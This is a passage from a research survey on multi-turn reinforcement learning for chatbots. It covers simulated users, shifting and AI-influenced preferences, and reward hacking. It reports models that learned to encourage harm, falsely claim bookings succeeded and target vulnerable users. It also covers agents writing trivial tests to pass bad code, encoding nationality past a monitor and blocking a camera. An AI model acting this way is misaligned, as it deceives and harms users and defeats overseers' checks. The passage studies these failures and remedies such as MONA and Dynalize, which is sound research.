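This training raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4, where 100 means full success in every scenario. The score reached only −4.9 without turn rewards and +10.0 without subtracting the average. In scenarios about holding a boundary, all 15 models in the main comparison left the simulated user worse off on average, and the trained 8B model ended at just +0.2.

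### How simulated users differ from real ones

Qwen3-Max simulated the user during EIBench training. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulated the user in testing, the trained 8B model scored +16.6 instead of +22.4, so it kept most of its improvement. Scores fell most in comforting and building rapport, where success depends more on what a particular user finds warm.

Changing the simulator also changed how the trained model ranked against others. A 32-billion-parameter version scored +28.7 with the simulator it trained on, higher than all 15 models in the main comparison. With DeepSeek's simulator it scored +18.9, behind seven of them. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek also each ranked higher when they simulated the user themselves. Qwen3-Max ranked third with itself and eleventh with DeepSeek, while DeepSeek ranked second with itself and tenth with Qwen3-Max.

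Zhu and colleagues then asked people to talk to two unnamed models in the same scenario and choose the better one, collecting more than 4,000 judgements. Excluding each simulator's own model, the human ranking correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's and 0.70 with DeepSeek's. All three rankings placed the same two small models last, which helps raise these figures. The rankings agreed less at the top. People ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first and Gemini 3 Flash second, but Qwen3-Max ranked them fourth and eighth. Sampled conversations suggest that people valued phrases such as "let's figure this out together" more than the simulators did. The participants were also playing assigned roles, so this comparison doesn't show how people in real distress would react.

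Simulators can also be too cooperative. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Tarek Naous and colleagues found that models trained as assistants are poor at simulating users, and that better assistants are worse at it. They trained a model on real users' messages. GPT-4o's success rate in coding and mathematics conversations was 57.4% when this model played the user, compared with 74.6% when a prompted assistant did.

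A policy trained with an overly clear and patient simulator gets little practice with people who leave out details or lose interest. It may also learn phrases that please the simulator but not real users. Changing the judge doesn't test for either problem. When Zhang and colleagues replaced MICA's judge with two other models, EMPA scores varied by at most 2.7 points, but the same model still played the user.

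## Preferences that change, and preferences the model changes

A simulated user usually keeps the same tastes and goals throughout training, but real people don't. Preference drift is change over time in what users or raters prefer, so that earlier feedback misstates what they want now. The term covers three situations that call for different remedies:

- One user's wishes change, between conversations or in the middle of one. The policy has to work out what the user wants now.
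- The standards of a whole population or rater pool change over months. The developer has to decide how much old comparisons should still count.
- The policy itself changes what people want. Collecting newer feedback doesn't solve this, because the newest feedback already reflects the policy's influence.

A reward model can also become less accurate while preferences stay the same, because training changes what the policy writes.

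People can change their answers without changing their preferences. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

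Random slips alone could produce such figures. A person who gives their usual answer 90% of the time will answer the same case differently twice in a row 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), without any change of mind. But Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and these models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some people had come to consider fewer factors, while others seemed to choose more randomly. A developer should follow a considered change of mind and ignore changes caused by tiredness, but can't distinguish the two from the choices alone. The study also provides little evidence about how quickly a rater pool's standards change over a year.

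### When a user's wishes change

Ordinary chat logs don't record when or why a user's preferences changed. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, avoid this problem by deciding the changes first and generating the conversations afterwards. The simulated user has a hidden state u_t, a list of current preferences. The reward for reply r in context x is:

R(x, r; u_t)

The history affects this reward only through the user's current state. A reward model is given the history but not the state, so it has to infer the state. If it relies on an outdated preference, it ranks replies by a reward that no longer reflects what the user wants.

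The test works as follows:

1. A generator gives a simulated user a set of linked preferences. For example, diet affects the choice of restaurant.
2. It creates life events over six months. Each event has a 15% chance of changing two to five linked preferences.
3. A language model writes the conversations. The user mentions the event but doesn't say which preferences it changed.
4. At least 30 days after the user last expressed a preference, a situation comes up in which it matters.
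5. The model under test picks one of five replies. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old one.

In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, a Socratic reply fits what she said earlier but not what she wants now.

The 15% figure is based on a study of 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This count includes large moves that would have happened without the event, so it may overstate the effect of events.

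The 4,245 questions come with histories averaging about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens. The best of the 25 models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The questions are hard partly because Li, Paranjape and colleagues deliberately kept only those that five models all got wrong without the history.

If errors were spread evenly, the outdated reply would account for 25% of wrong answers. It accounted for 29.2% on average, and for more than 25% in every model. Accuracy was also 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects are small, and models often failed for other reasons, since they also scored low on unchanged preferences.

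In a smaller but more informative experiment with 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon received only the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later signs of the new preference. They scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history. When the user added one sentence stating the change, the models' scores rose by 22 and 11 points. This suggests that the models often failed to infer the change even when they had the relevant conversations.

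When shown the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three annotators chose the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. In the other questions, the event may not clearly imply the change. A new chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion. A real assistant could ask her, but the multiple-choice format doesn't allow that.

Searching the history for relevant passages doesn't solve the problem either. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size found it for 22.1%. A message about a new job shares few words with a question about being liked.

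*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) stores lasting and temporary preferences separately, using two lists of numbers for each user. One persists across sessions, while the other fades during a session and resets at the end. Together they determine which saved preferences the assistant receives. Both change after the user's next message, with words such as "incorrect" counting against the preferences just used and "thanks" counting in their favour. The method had similar task success to a strong baseline that writes notes after each session, but needed less effort from users. However, the simulated users kept the same preferences across sessions, so the test doesn't show how quickly the lasting list would adapt to a real change.

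### Giving older comparisons less weight

When a rater pool's standards change, old comparisons become less accurate but may still be useful. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, describe non-stationary DPO, a method they first released in 2024. It multiplies the DPO loss for each comparison by:

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

Here t is the time step at which the rater chose, and T is the current step. This γ discounts past comparisons, not future rewards. If γ is 0.95, a comparison from the current step has a weight of 1, one from 14 steps earlier has 0.49, and one from 50 steps earlier has 0.08.

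Suppose raters compare a fuller answer with a briefer one over 100 weeks, with the same number of comparisons each week. Until week 80, 70% prefer the fuller answer, and after that 30% do. The table shows what a Bradley-Terry model would predict. The last column gives the number of equally weighted weeks that would produce the same random error.

| γ | Predicted share preferring the fuller answer | Equivalent weeks of data |
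|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 62% | 100 |
| 0.95 | 44% | 39 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 19 |

Without weighting, the model favours the answer that most raters now reject. A smaller γ brings the prediction closer to the current 30% but makes it noisier. Son and colleagues derive an error bound that reflects this added noise. It shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) for n comparisons, while standard bounds for fixed preferences shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much.

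To test the method, they simulated drift by labelling existing replies with one reward model before a chosen date and another after it. When the change came late and affected most comparisons, Llama 2 7B was up to 20 percentage points more accurate when trained with the weights than with ordinary DPO. When nothing changed, the two methods did equally well. In one group of tests, however, the formula for γ used the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

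Later work applies similar ideas over much shorter periods. When people score an agent's behaviour in real time, their standards can shift as they watch, so *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) compares only scores given within the same five seconds. If a rater gradually becomes stricter, both scores in a pair shift by about the same amount and their order stays the same. The method doesn't help if the rater starts to want something different. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) adjusts both the weight of a DPO comparison and how strongly training keeps the policy near its starting model, depending on the turn in the conversation.

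Age is only a rough guide to whether a comparison is outdated. A judgement about which of two proofs is correct doesn't become outdated, but time-based weighting discounts it as much as it discounts an equally old judgement about tone. Time-based weighting also gives the most weight to the newest preferences, even if the policy has shaped them.

### When the policy can change the standard

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to include a person who can change. The person has a cognitive state θ, which covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Two functions describe each turn:

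P(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t) = probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state

R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)) = reward for the turn, as judged by the person in cognitive state θ

An action can change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it. Before developers can say which policy is best, they have to choose whether to use the person's judgement at the start of the interaction, at each turn or at the end.

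In one of their examples, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he is a believer at the next turn. If it leaves him alone, he is his ordinary self at the next turn. His rewards are:

| Bob's state | Shown conspiracy theories | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −100 | 10 |
| Believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his ordinary state and the interaction lasts three turns:

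| Preferences used to judge | Always show | Never show | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 30 | Never show |
| Current at each turn | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | Always show |
| Final | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 30 | Always show |

With current preferences, the system tolerates Bob's first objection because his later approval outweighs it. With final preferences, that objection no longer counts, because Bob is by then a believer and approves of everything that led him to believe.

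Optimizing for a person's initial preferences seems safest here, but it can lock the person into them. If Bob starts out believing conspiracy theories, the best policy by that standard is always to show them to him. If he happened to return to his ordinary state, the system would push him back toward believing them. Retraining on his new preferences may not help, because by then he may again be asking to see the theories.

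The mathematics doesn't determine which choice is right. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges. Many people would want the system to influence Diana but not Bob.

### How ordinary training makes the choice

Common training methods implicitly adopt one of these standards. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time use current preferences, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard preference training is closer to using final preferences, because raters judge a reply after reading it. Flattery or a confident tone can therefore raise the rating by changing the rater's opinion.

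Training against a fixed reward model over long simulated conversations resembles optimizing for the user's initial preferences. For example, a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses an unhealthy way of thinking may keep encouraging it, even though he would otherwise have come to question it.

Whether influence is worthwhile also depends on the horizon. Converting Bob loses 110 points at the first turn, because he scores −100 instead of 10, and gains 90 points at each later turn, because he scores 100 instead of 10. With current preferences, influence lowers the total score over two turns but raises it over three. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible cognitive states and a predictable, irreversible change between them. If the average reward per turn is higher after the change than it could be without it, influence is optimal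 over a long enough horizon.

Looking further ahead helped the policies in earlier sections ask useful questions, but it can also let a policy gain reward by influencing the user's preferences. A very short horizon isn't a complete safeguard, because only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later.

### Eight objectives and their costs

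Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows the best action under each objective for Bob, who starts in his ordinary state, and for Derek, who wants most of all to be a poet. Derek's assistant could push him to become one, but he would then hate being one.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | Influence | Leave alone | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
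| Final preferences | Influence | Influence | Ignores any objection that the person later drops |
| Initial preferences | Leave alone | Influence | Locks preferences in, and can make the later person miserable |
| Preferences the person would have had without the AI | Leave alone | Influence | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Current preferences, but only with policies that leave preferences on their natural course | Leave alone | Leave alone | Often permits only inaction |
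| Current preferences, next turn only | Leave alone | Influence | Misses long-term effects and limits what the system can do |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from them |
| Only policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone | Often permits only inaction |

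The two objectives that stop the model from influencing either man also stop it from getting Diana off the sofa. In these examples, they avoid harmful influence by ruling out useful influence too, which would defeat the purpose of a tutor or therapist.

Comparisons made within each of Bob's two states can't establish that his scores in both are on the same scale. A defender of current preferences would have to assume that they are to argue that converting Bob is right if he really gains more than he loses. If ordinary Bob's objection were scored at −1,000 instead of −100, he would no longer gain more than he loses from being converted over three turns.

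Another reply is to include θ in the state and use one reward function that depends on it. This is mathematically possible, but the developer still has to decide which version of the person judges each turn. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective will suit every case. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles the matter.

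### Training on approval that can be won by manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when training rewards approval from simulated users. The experiments started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the users, received positive or negative feedback, and was trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

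They used four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted approval for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they did, they enjoyed it at first and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks.
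- **Politics.** Users asked about political topics. The model learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In a further therapy experiment, the only users who rewarded it were those whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users' descriptions suggested that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harm in that group and behave normally with everyone else.

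Such targeting is easy to miss. If 2% of users get harmful replies, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of those users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little difference. Adding safety data to training improved scores on safety tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. Using a judge to remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

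The experiment shows that approval can reward manipulation, but not how common this would be among real users. The descriptions made vulnerable users unusually easy to recognise, and every conversation had only one or two turns. Most of the learned behaviours also exploited wishes or blind spots that users already had. The advice task comes closest to Bob's case, because the model's reply changed what users did and therefore how they later rated it.

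### Evidence from people, and a model of lock-in

Studies with people show that AI conversations can change beliefs and behaviour, for better or worse. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic models made people more dependent on AI and less inclined to help others. It also cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being did not improve.

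These studies show that AI can influence real people, and Williams and colleagues showed that training can select for influence over simulated people. None of this work shows that training can select for influence over real people.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, examine how assistants could hold a population's values in place. In their model, circumstances keep changing and people adjust their values to keep up. Each assistant learns its user's values with a delay and pulls the user back towards what it has learned. If circumstances change at a constant rate, the user's values end up behind by:

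lag in time steps = (α + λ) / (λw)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and w is how fast the user adapts to new circumstances. With the default values of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps. It falls to 25 if the assistant updates four times as fast, and to 20 if there is no pull.

The user may not notice the delay, because the gap between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them depends on λ but not on α. A stronger pull therefore leaves the user further behind without making the assistant seem more out of touch. However, the model uses no human data and assumes that some set of values suits current circumstances best. It also assumes that an assistant knows only its user's past values, but an assistant that presented new arguments might speed up adaptation.

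### Training for well-being

In August 2026, Anderson and colleagues argued that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They reason that people increasingly bring chatbots decisions about relationships, habits and goals, and that the most welcome answer to these may not be the most helpful. Training on immediate approval rewards the welcome answer, as it did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

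In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply once. Repeated for weeks, it can stop the user from assessing the situation honestly, although no single reply looks bad. They suggest three sources of reward, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as offering sympathy without endorsing the user's interpretation. Researchers would have to check that these features predict good outcomes.
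2. Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions to reward earlier turns.
3. Compare whole conversations by their later results, such as whether the user regrets a decision.

One objection is that this is paternalistic, because the assistant would put someone else's idea of a good life ahead of what the user asks for. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode and the assistant's role. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with the user, and a "coach" challenges them. The assistant would explain its objections briefly, and the user could always overrule it. Anderson and colleagues accept that default settings and labels would still steer users.

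A user's earlier and later wishes still conflict even if the user has the right to overrule the assistant. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. An assistant she can overrule can't hold her to the plan when she is most tempted, but one she can't overrule enforces a wish she may have sincerely given up.

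The other main objection is about measurement. Few users may answer a survey weeks later, those who do may not be typical, and the answers are private. Anderson and colleagues propose voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible, along with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They point out that engagement and retention, the usual alternatives, also affect people's lives and receive less scrutiny.

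Changed preferences are a harder problem for regret surveys than missing responses. People answer using their final preferences, so Bob the believer would report no regret. Later ratings worked well in the television-shopping experiment because buyers had learned a fact about the product. They are less reliable when the assistant may have changed what the person values. Training the policy on answers given weeks later also lengthens the horizon, which gives it more opportunity to influence those answers.

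A fixed questionnaire avoids some of this by applying the same standard to everyone, but its designers decide what counts as well-being. If the company chooses the questionnaire, trains on the answers and reports the results, it is evaluating its own work. Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what each mode optimises and to repeat the same evaluations after major updates. Outsiders could check the results more independently if they also used measures not used in training.

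## Reward hacking over many turns

A measure not used in training can also reveal reward hacking. For example, Choudhury's agent completed fewer tasks while its step scores kept rising. Learned reward models are prone to exploitation even with single replies, and long interactions give the policy more ways to exploit them.

### Why a reward model becomes less accurate during training

A reward model learns from an earlier policy's outputs. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. A reply can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimising harder for high scores produces more overrated replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect, known as overoptimisation.

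Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have cost too much. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of them, and then optimised a policy against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier it makes them than the starting model did. With d as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

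after reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

after choosing the best of n samples: d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the second formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

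The fall in the gold score suggests that the proxy makes more than random errors. Some errors may grow, for example, as replies become less like the training data. Random errors alone wouldn't explain the fall. If quality and error were independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in the proxy's score would still be a real gain in quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. Leaving out constants, they find that the achievable gain grows as:

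√min(K, ln M)

Once the KL divergence K exceeds roughly ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, more optimisation brings no further gain and may make the policy worse. More data raises this limit very slowly. When the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about 1,000⁴, or a trillion. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments used only opening prompts, but Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make the problem worse.

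### What many turns add

KL divergence from the starting model adds up over turns. If a policy diverges by 0.5 nats at each reply, a typical reply is about 1.6 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model. Over 64 turns the total is 32 nats, and a typical trajectory is about 80 trillion times as likely. A reward model that scores whole trajectories may then have to score text quite unlike anything in its training data.

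The policy also writes much of the history that the reward model takes as input, so odd habits in early replies become part of the context for scoring later ones. This can help if the reward model penalises visible repetition, or hurt if the history itself raises the score.

Early turns can also set up a later exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*. They define it as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and includes at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient alone. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests can write very easy ones and then pass them with bad code. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that rewarding only the final state leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained.

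There is still little research on this kind of exploit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) notes that many evaluations emphasise short tasks, and *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves multi-turn hacking to future work.

### Counselling scores that rose and then fell

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues reported overoptimisation in a model for mental health counselling. They trained their reward model on about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' annotations. The policy, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, wrote single replies to existing conversation histories.

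MindEval provided an independent measure of quality. In it, the policy counsels 50 simulated patients for ten turns each, and a judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6 on five criteria. A second experiment trained a policy to write short stories, which a benchmark scored out of 100. The table compares ordinary training with the paper's method, Dynalize.

| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score after 200 steps | Reward model's score late in training |
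|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the benchmark scores rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. About half of the decline in counselling came from one criterion, which covers natural language without repeated phrases or templates. The clinical accuracy score fell much less, from 3.66 to 3.54.

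By the end, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, but a reward model that scores replies separately cannot detect that most of them begin the same way.

Dynalize adds penalties for such habits while training continues:

1. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent rollouts and their scores.
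2. It looks for bad habits in the rollouts that scored above their group's average, and adds at most one new penalty to a list.
3. A smaller judge checks every new rollout against the list.
4. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it.

The reward becomes:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Suppose one reply scores 1.6 but asks three questions at once and lectures the patient, while a plainer reply scores 0.9. Penalties for these two faults reduce the first reply's reward to 0.6, so training favours the plainer reply.

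The method found 20 penalties for counselling, including stacked questions, menus of options and unrequested explanations of psychology. After training on the reward model alone, over 90% of replies triggered at least one penalty, and the average reply triggered more than four, compared with fewer than two with Dynalize.

Dynalize's final counselling score was also higher than the best score from ordinary training, so the penalties helped more than stopping ordinary training at its peak would have. The same model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, but the lead was similar or larger with two other judges. All three judges were language models, so clinicians or patients might still disagree with them.

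### Several replies, and a retrained reward model

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether multi-turn training alone would prevent the hacking. The policy wrote up to four replies in each conversation, and another language model played the patient. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, including the policy's own earlier replies. The reward for the whole rollout was the average of these scores.

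The result was much the same. Without penalties, the MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward model's score continued to rise. With Dynalize, the MindEval score stayed high. Several of the same habits also appeared, such as stacked questions.

Each of these habits fits within a single reply, so the experiment shows that ordinary exploits persist through multi-turn training, but not that the policy learned to set up an exploit in one turn and use it in another. The reward was also an average of scores for single replies, with no score for how the patient was doing at the end.

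The multi-turn version counts each penalty once per rollout, however many replies trigger it. This may weaken the penalty for constant repetition. Suppose a habit adds 0.6 to the score of every reply that contains it, and the penalty is still 0.5. Using the habit in one of four replies raises the average score by 0.15, which is less than the penalty. Using it in all four raises the average by 0.6, leaving a net gain of 0.1 after the penalty.

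Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on the exploits. Baldo and colleagues paired high-scoring replies that triggered no penalties with replies to the same prompts that triggered at least one. They trained a new reward model on the original data plus about 15,000 of these pairs. The policy exploited the new model too, mostly in different ways, and the benchmark score again rose and fell. Test accuracy was 78.5% for the old reward model and 78.6% for the new one.

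*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a similar cycle with a small judge. The policy learned to write very long replies, ask needless questions and repeat recent turns word for word. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these exploits, but the length reward led to new ones.

Dynalize responds faster than retraining, but it can act only after a habit has appeared in several rollouts and the language model has flagged it as bad. It will not penalise an exploit that the model rates as good work. The judge also adds computing time to every rollout.

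### A reward for making someone laugh

Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, looked for exploits before a policy could find them. The aim was to make a model good-humoured while it shared an office task, such as sorting a supply closet, with another model. After each of the policy's replies, an "audience" model continued the conversation as another participant. The policy received a higher reward if the audience model was likely to begin its response with laughter.

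Adding "Haha!" to a reply raised the logarithm of that probability by 6.36 on average, which corresponds to a factor of nearly 600. The obvious remedy was to remove laughter from the policy's messages before scoring them, but the policy could still gain from its partner's laughter. On turns after the partner had laughed, the humour score rose by about 0.10, whatever the policy had written.

In principle, a policy could use one joke to earn extra reward for several dull replies. To prevent this, Larson removed laughter from both speakers' messages in the copy that the audience model reads. Eight common forms, including "lol" and "Haha!", then had almost no effect. Three emoji and "xD" still had an effect because they were not on the removal list.

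Another candidate reward favoured replies that were surprising but made sense in hindsight. It accepted 13 of 50 replies whose words had been shuffled at random, and 12 of 50 witty ones. Adding a fluency check led it to reject the shuffled replies, but the combined reward also rejected some witty ones and failed further tests, so Larson did not use it.

Larson planted these exploits as tests, and the trained policies showed no sign of using the gaps that remained. The final training run raised a combined score for relevance, variety and humour from 0.65 to 0.74. The humour part rose by 0.009, below the target of 0.015 Larson had set in advance. For comparison, the partner's laughter had distorted the humour score by about eleven times that amount on the turns it affected.

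### Rewarding a forecast instead of the outcome

Unlike penalties and filters, which require someone to recognise the exploit, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) is meant to work even when nobody does. Google DeepMind researchers developed it to stop a policy from learning to take a step because of what that step makes possible later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions by their reward plus the value of what follows:

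π(s_t) = argmax over a of [r(s_t, a) + expected V(s_(t+1))]

MONA replaces the value, which comes from experience, with an overseer's forecast:

π(s_t) = argmax over a of [r_I(s_t, a) + r_A(s_t, a)]

Here r_I is the immediate reward. The approval r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without observing the action's consequences. In practice, the algorithm splits each trajectory into single steps and trains on each separately, so a later reward is never credited to an earlier action.

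The following invented figures apply this to an agent that writes tests and then code. A judge checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough:

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for passing them | Ordinary return at step 1 | MONA's reward at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easy, but MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer them. If the overseer expected thorough tests to lead to better code and added 0.3 to the reward for writing them, MONA would favour thorough tests.

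Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both in the first two:

- **Tests and code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it often repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
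- **Loan applications.** The same model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The correct answers matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average without using nationality was 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by describing English applicants' finances more negatively, which the monitor didn't catch. The MONA agent reached about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its results.
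- **Boxes and a camera.** An agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push in both and score twice.

Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that, in data released with the original study, ordinary training led to the camera exploit 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA and ideal forecasts, these rates were 0% and 99.9%.

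MONA also removed the exploit from an agent that already used it every time. Because that agent had already found the exploit, this result is stronger evidence than the others that MONA changes what training rewards. But both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the longer task was a toy grid. None of the three tasks shows how well MONA works over dozens of turns.

### Whether the overseer can foresee what matters

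MONA depends on the forecast for any long-term planning. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it finds an optimal policy if the forecast equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy. If the forecast instead equals that value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards.

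Real forecasts contain errors. In the camera task, adding noise to the forecasts made the agent less likely to push the box in at all. Letting the agent look a few steps ahead restored good performance without leading to the exploit, even when the noise was large.

A developer might want to improve the forecasts by checking what happens next, but this can bring the exploit back. In one loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the copy's success served as the approval signal for the agent. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the copy responded to that tone.

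MONA therefore can't use step scores based on real or simulated continuations. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the simulated outcomes that made shopping advice more honest may likewise reward a step for setting up a later exploit.

Heath tested learned models as the source of approval in the camera task. One model estimated the chance of the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance of the exploit, and the difference between the two was the reward. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

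That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Heath accepts that the approval may have been too weak to teach anything. The approval models also learned from labelled examples of the exploit, which an overseer couldn't provide without being able to recognise it.

### What ability MONA gives up

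An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have given it low approval.

In Go, the final score reliably shows who won, so long-term training on it is safe. In a task with an imperfect reward, a surprising strategy with a high score may be a brilliant solution or an exploit. MONA gives up such solutions to avoid the exploits. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised better monitoring first. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also acknowledges a loss of performance.

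Training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. The loan agent avoided the monitor's penalties and still used nationality. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

### Exploits that fit in one step

MONA does not prevent exploits that earn reward immediately. A flattering reply can win approval by itself, and so can a counselling reply that asks three questions at once. In the coding task, the agent could write good tests and then hard-code the expected answers. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

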